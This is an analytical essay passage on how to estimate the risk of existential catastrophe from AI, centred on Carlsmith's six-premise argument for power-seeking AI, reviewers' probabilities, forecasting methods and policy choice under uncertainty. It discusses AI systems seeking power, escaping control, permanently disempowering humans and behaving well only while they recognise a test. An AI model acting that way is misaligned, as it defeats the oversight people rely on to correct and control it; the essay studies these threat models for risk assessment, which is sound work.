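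Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 8.3% if AI belongs with ten technologies that transformed the world, none of which wiped out humanity, and 0.1% if it belongs with 1,000 ordinary inventions. The count of past human extinctions must also be zero, since nobody would be alive to record one.

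A good theory can help estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have never seen an impact destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have tried to prove that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these theorems. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that people can't conceive of all the relevant events, a condition that John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty".

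That leaves judgement, and a forecaster's record can't show whether her judgement is good enough. Short-run accuracy hasn't been linked to long-run beliefs, and very small probabilities are hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. This assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. The 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

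Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reached a related conclusion about major industrial accidents. They think expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for "well understood local causal mechanisms". Experience builds skill only when people learn how their earlier estimates turned out. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature with predicting how the international community will respond to climate change. A forecast of AI catastrophe involves both kinds of question. A specialist may know how a training method changes an AI system's behaviour but have no special insight into what governments would do if the system escaped control.

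### What a number can do without a record

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Everyone accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", but she could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Giving a number makes her meaning clear and lets other people compare their views with hers and see when she changes her mind. The number need not convey how much evidence she has. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and people can ask her separately about the evidence for her estimate.

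He goes further and writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That number depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. Equal shares for extinction and survival give extinction 50%. If survival is split into a future that humans control and one they don't, equal shares give extinction 33%. He argues more convincingly that people do know some relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that this knowledge justifies starting well below 50%.

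Regulators can't avoid the question by declining to name a figure. A regulator who allows the release of an AI system is acting as though the chance that it is dangerous is below the threshold at which blocking it would be better. But her decision shows only that she treats the chance as below that threshold, and she can make it without a precise probability.

Consistency narrows the choice a little more. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, describes de Finetti's link between belief and frequency. If a person thinks the order of repeated trials makes no difference, and knows only how often an outcome occurs, she must give that outcome a probability equal to its frequency on the next trial. Extinction has no repeated trials, so no frequency can fix her belief. She still can't consistently give extinction a higher probability than the death of at least a tenth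 of humanity, or give six premises together a higher probability than the least likely of them. But someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both meet these requirements.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object to governments using such figures to restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, when officials can't justify the figures to the people affected. Their demand for justification is reasonable, but it applies to their own forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and a reader replied that if nobody can forecast this risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in that claim either.

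### How Carlsmith got to 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how likely it is that a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which needn't involve extinction.

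Carlsmith's employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, asked others to review his argument, and a group of superforecasters reviewed it in 2023. The table compares his figures with the superforecasters' combined figures and with those of two reviewers near opposite extremes, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Thorstad. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
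|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
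| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| **Overall estimate given** | About 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct. The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their combined answers. Combining answers before multiplying them can produce such a gap even if nobody made a mistake. Kokotajlo's overall estimate also exceeds the product of his answers, perhaps because he counted catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

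Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. The third and fifth premises account for a factor of roughly 140,000, and the other four account for a factor of only 14. The two reviewers gave similar answers on whether people will be able to build these systems, so agreeing on a date for powerful AI would hardly narrow the gap between their products.

Carlsmith calls his figure unstable. When he assigned low and high probabilities to all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also notes that he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

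In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new values for the premises. Even if the first two were certain, the original values for the other four would give a product of only 9.9%. He must therefore have raised at least one of those four, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the argument, for which he had originally added a percentage point or two.

### Do long chains make risks look small?

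Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, thinks multiplying probabilities across many steps tends to produce misleadingly low estimates. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance at each.

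Yudkowsky describes three errors people can make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. They may not raise their estimates for later steps enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded. They may overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to avoid very high probabilities, which distorts the total more when there are more steps. If six steps each deserve 95% but a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, her total is 26% instead of 74%.

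People also make the opposite errors. Van Gelder's *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses people's failure to multiply probabilities along a chain at all. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%, though success may sound almost certain. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns about lists of alternative routes. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a modest-sounding 5% chance, give a 40% chance of at least one disaster.

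Carlsmith tested his own argument for this bias by compressing it into three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer, though he admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The gap between 4.6% and 77% reflects their disagreement about AI rather than the number of steps, since both used the same short version. Soares still thinks multi-stage reasoning made his own answer too low. A fair test would randomly assign similar forecasters to the long or short version.

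### Ranges in place of a single figure

An evaluator who is unsure whether a probability is 40% can give a range such as 25–50%, as *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests. Philosophers call this an *imprecise probability*. The range shows that the evidence doesn't single out one number, but someone may still have to choose one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a cautious analyst can use the upper end of a range, and one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower. A regulator who acts on risks above 5% could therefore use Carlsmith's range of 1–40% to justify either acting or not acting.

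In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates evidence for an outcome from ignorance about it. Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" that a roll will show a star is 17%. As many as four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 67%. A single probability, such as the 33% suggested by the three visible sides, does not show how much is unknown.

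Under Lohn's method, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. Or she might have almost no evidence, in which case Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A government might respond to the first case with precautions and to the second with research.

However, the results depend heavily on how analysts treat ignorance and conflict between experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn acknowledges that such rules can produce paradoxes and that experts have less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

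Another approach keeps ordinary probabilities but gives each step a spread of possible values. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* does this for catastrophe from out-of-control AI and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3%. The 3% figure can reassure people too much. If three equally credible models put a risk at 1% and a fourth puts it at 41%, the risk is probably 1%, but a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the disaster happens is 11 cents, because the four estimates average 11%.

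### Words and confidence labels

Analysts can also sort risks into broad bands. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that does this for AI risks and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind each placement. Bands avoid false precision, but they can exaggerate a small difference between risks on either side of a boundary and hide a larger one between risks in the same band.

Verbal labels are worse than numbers for comparing opinions. Rae and Alexander report that people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" so differently that two experts who choose the same one probably don't mean the same thing. Numbers only partly solve this, because people also disagree about which numbers are large. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.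 Labels are most useful beside a number, to describe the evidence for it. "About 5%, mostly from judgement about steps nobody has observed" gives an official more information than "about 5%" or "low confidence" would.

### Choosing a policy without a single probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Compulsory safety testing costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 30%, while a ban on the technology costs 40 units and cuts it by 90%. The table gives each option's expected cost at three levels of risk. An option's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best option at the same level of risk.

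| Option | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Require testing | 1.7 | 8 | 71 | 21 |
| Ban | 40.1 | 41 | 50 | 39.1 |

A regulator who wants to minimize her largest possible regret would require testing, without having to decide which level of risk is right. If she wanted only to minimize the worst expected cost, she would choose the ban. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, she would require testing only if it had other benefits, such as preventing fraud, because it costs slightly more than doing nothing when the risk is 0.1%.

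These methods still require someone to set the ends of the range. If the regulator considers risks above 13% possible, a ban minimizes the worst-case regret. Someone who sets the top of the range at 20% will therefore disagree with someone who sets it at 10%, much as they would have disagreed over a single number.

Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes making decisions without probabilities, by criticising the possible actions until only one survives. This makes people give their reasons, but two policies may both survive until the deadline for a decision.

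Anyone who uses a forecast must also settle what it assumes people will do. A comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance that it destroys humanity is close to zero, but only because people would act, so the low figure is no reason to do nothing. Forecasters should therefore give a separate estimate for each policy under consideration.

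### A number can look firmer than its argument

People can agree closely on a probability without having a good argument for it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from Grace and colleagues' survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates. The AI researchers in the survey had answered anywhere from 0% to 100%. But the models were probably trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

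Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, disagreed enormously about his number, but because he had written out his premises and his reasons for each, they could say where they thought he went wrong. His argument therefore has more interactive objectivity than his 5% estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues for studying which assumptions matter, what evidence would change an assessment and which precautions work under many conditions, even when nobody can estimate the final probability precisely.

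### Which premises could evidence support?

Several independent sources can support the first two premises. Researchers can test what AI systems can do, and sales show whether customers will pay for systems that plan and act on their own. AI has advanced quickly since Carlsmith wrote in 2021, so his 65% for the first premise now looks low.

Evidence on the third premise is harder to interpret. Laboratory experiments and accidents show how today's systems misbehave, but the premise is about how hard it is to build safe versions of more capable systems compared with unsafe ones. Researchers could train pairs of systems, one with strong safeguards against seeking power and one without, and measure how much less useful the safeguards make a system. If this loss of usefulness shrank as systems became more capable, the premise would become less likely. But a system that recognises a test may behave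 well only until the test is over. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separately considers the claim that systems can tell training from real use, and testers can measure that ability directly.

Carlsmith's fourth premise has an observable threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused. A public record of losses caused by AI systems acting against their operators' wishes would show how close those losses are to the threshold and how quickly they are growing.

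The fifth rests mostly on judgement, and it is where the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith. Smaller failures can provide indirect evidence. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. His 40% should fall if companies and governments keep preventing repeats of the same kind of AI failure, and rise if it keeps recurring after they say they have fixed it. Neither pattern would be much evidence about a system capable enough to resist being stopped.

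No experiment can settle the sixth premise, because it is a judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. The superforecasters gave it 40% and Carlsmith gave it 95%, a gap that may reflect different values as much as different predictions. Forecasters could leave this premise out and report only the chance that humans permanently lose power, which is 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.
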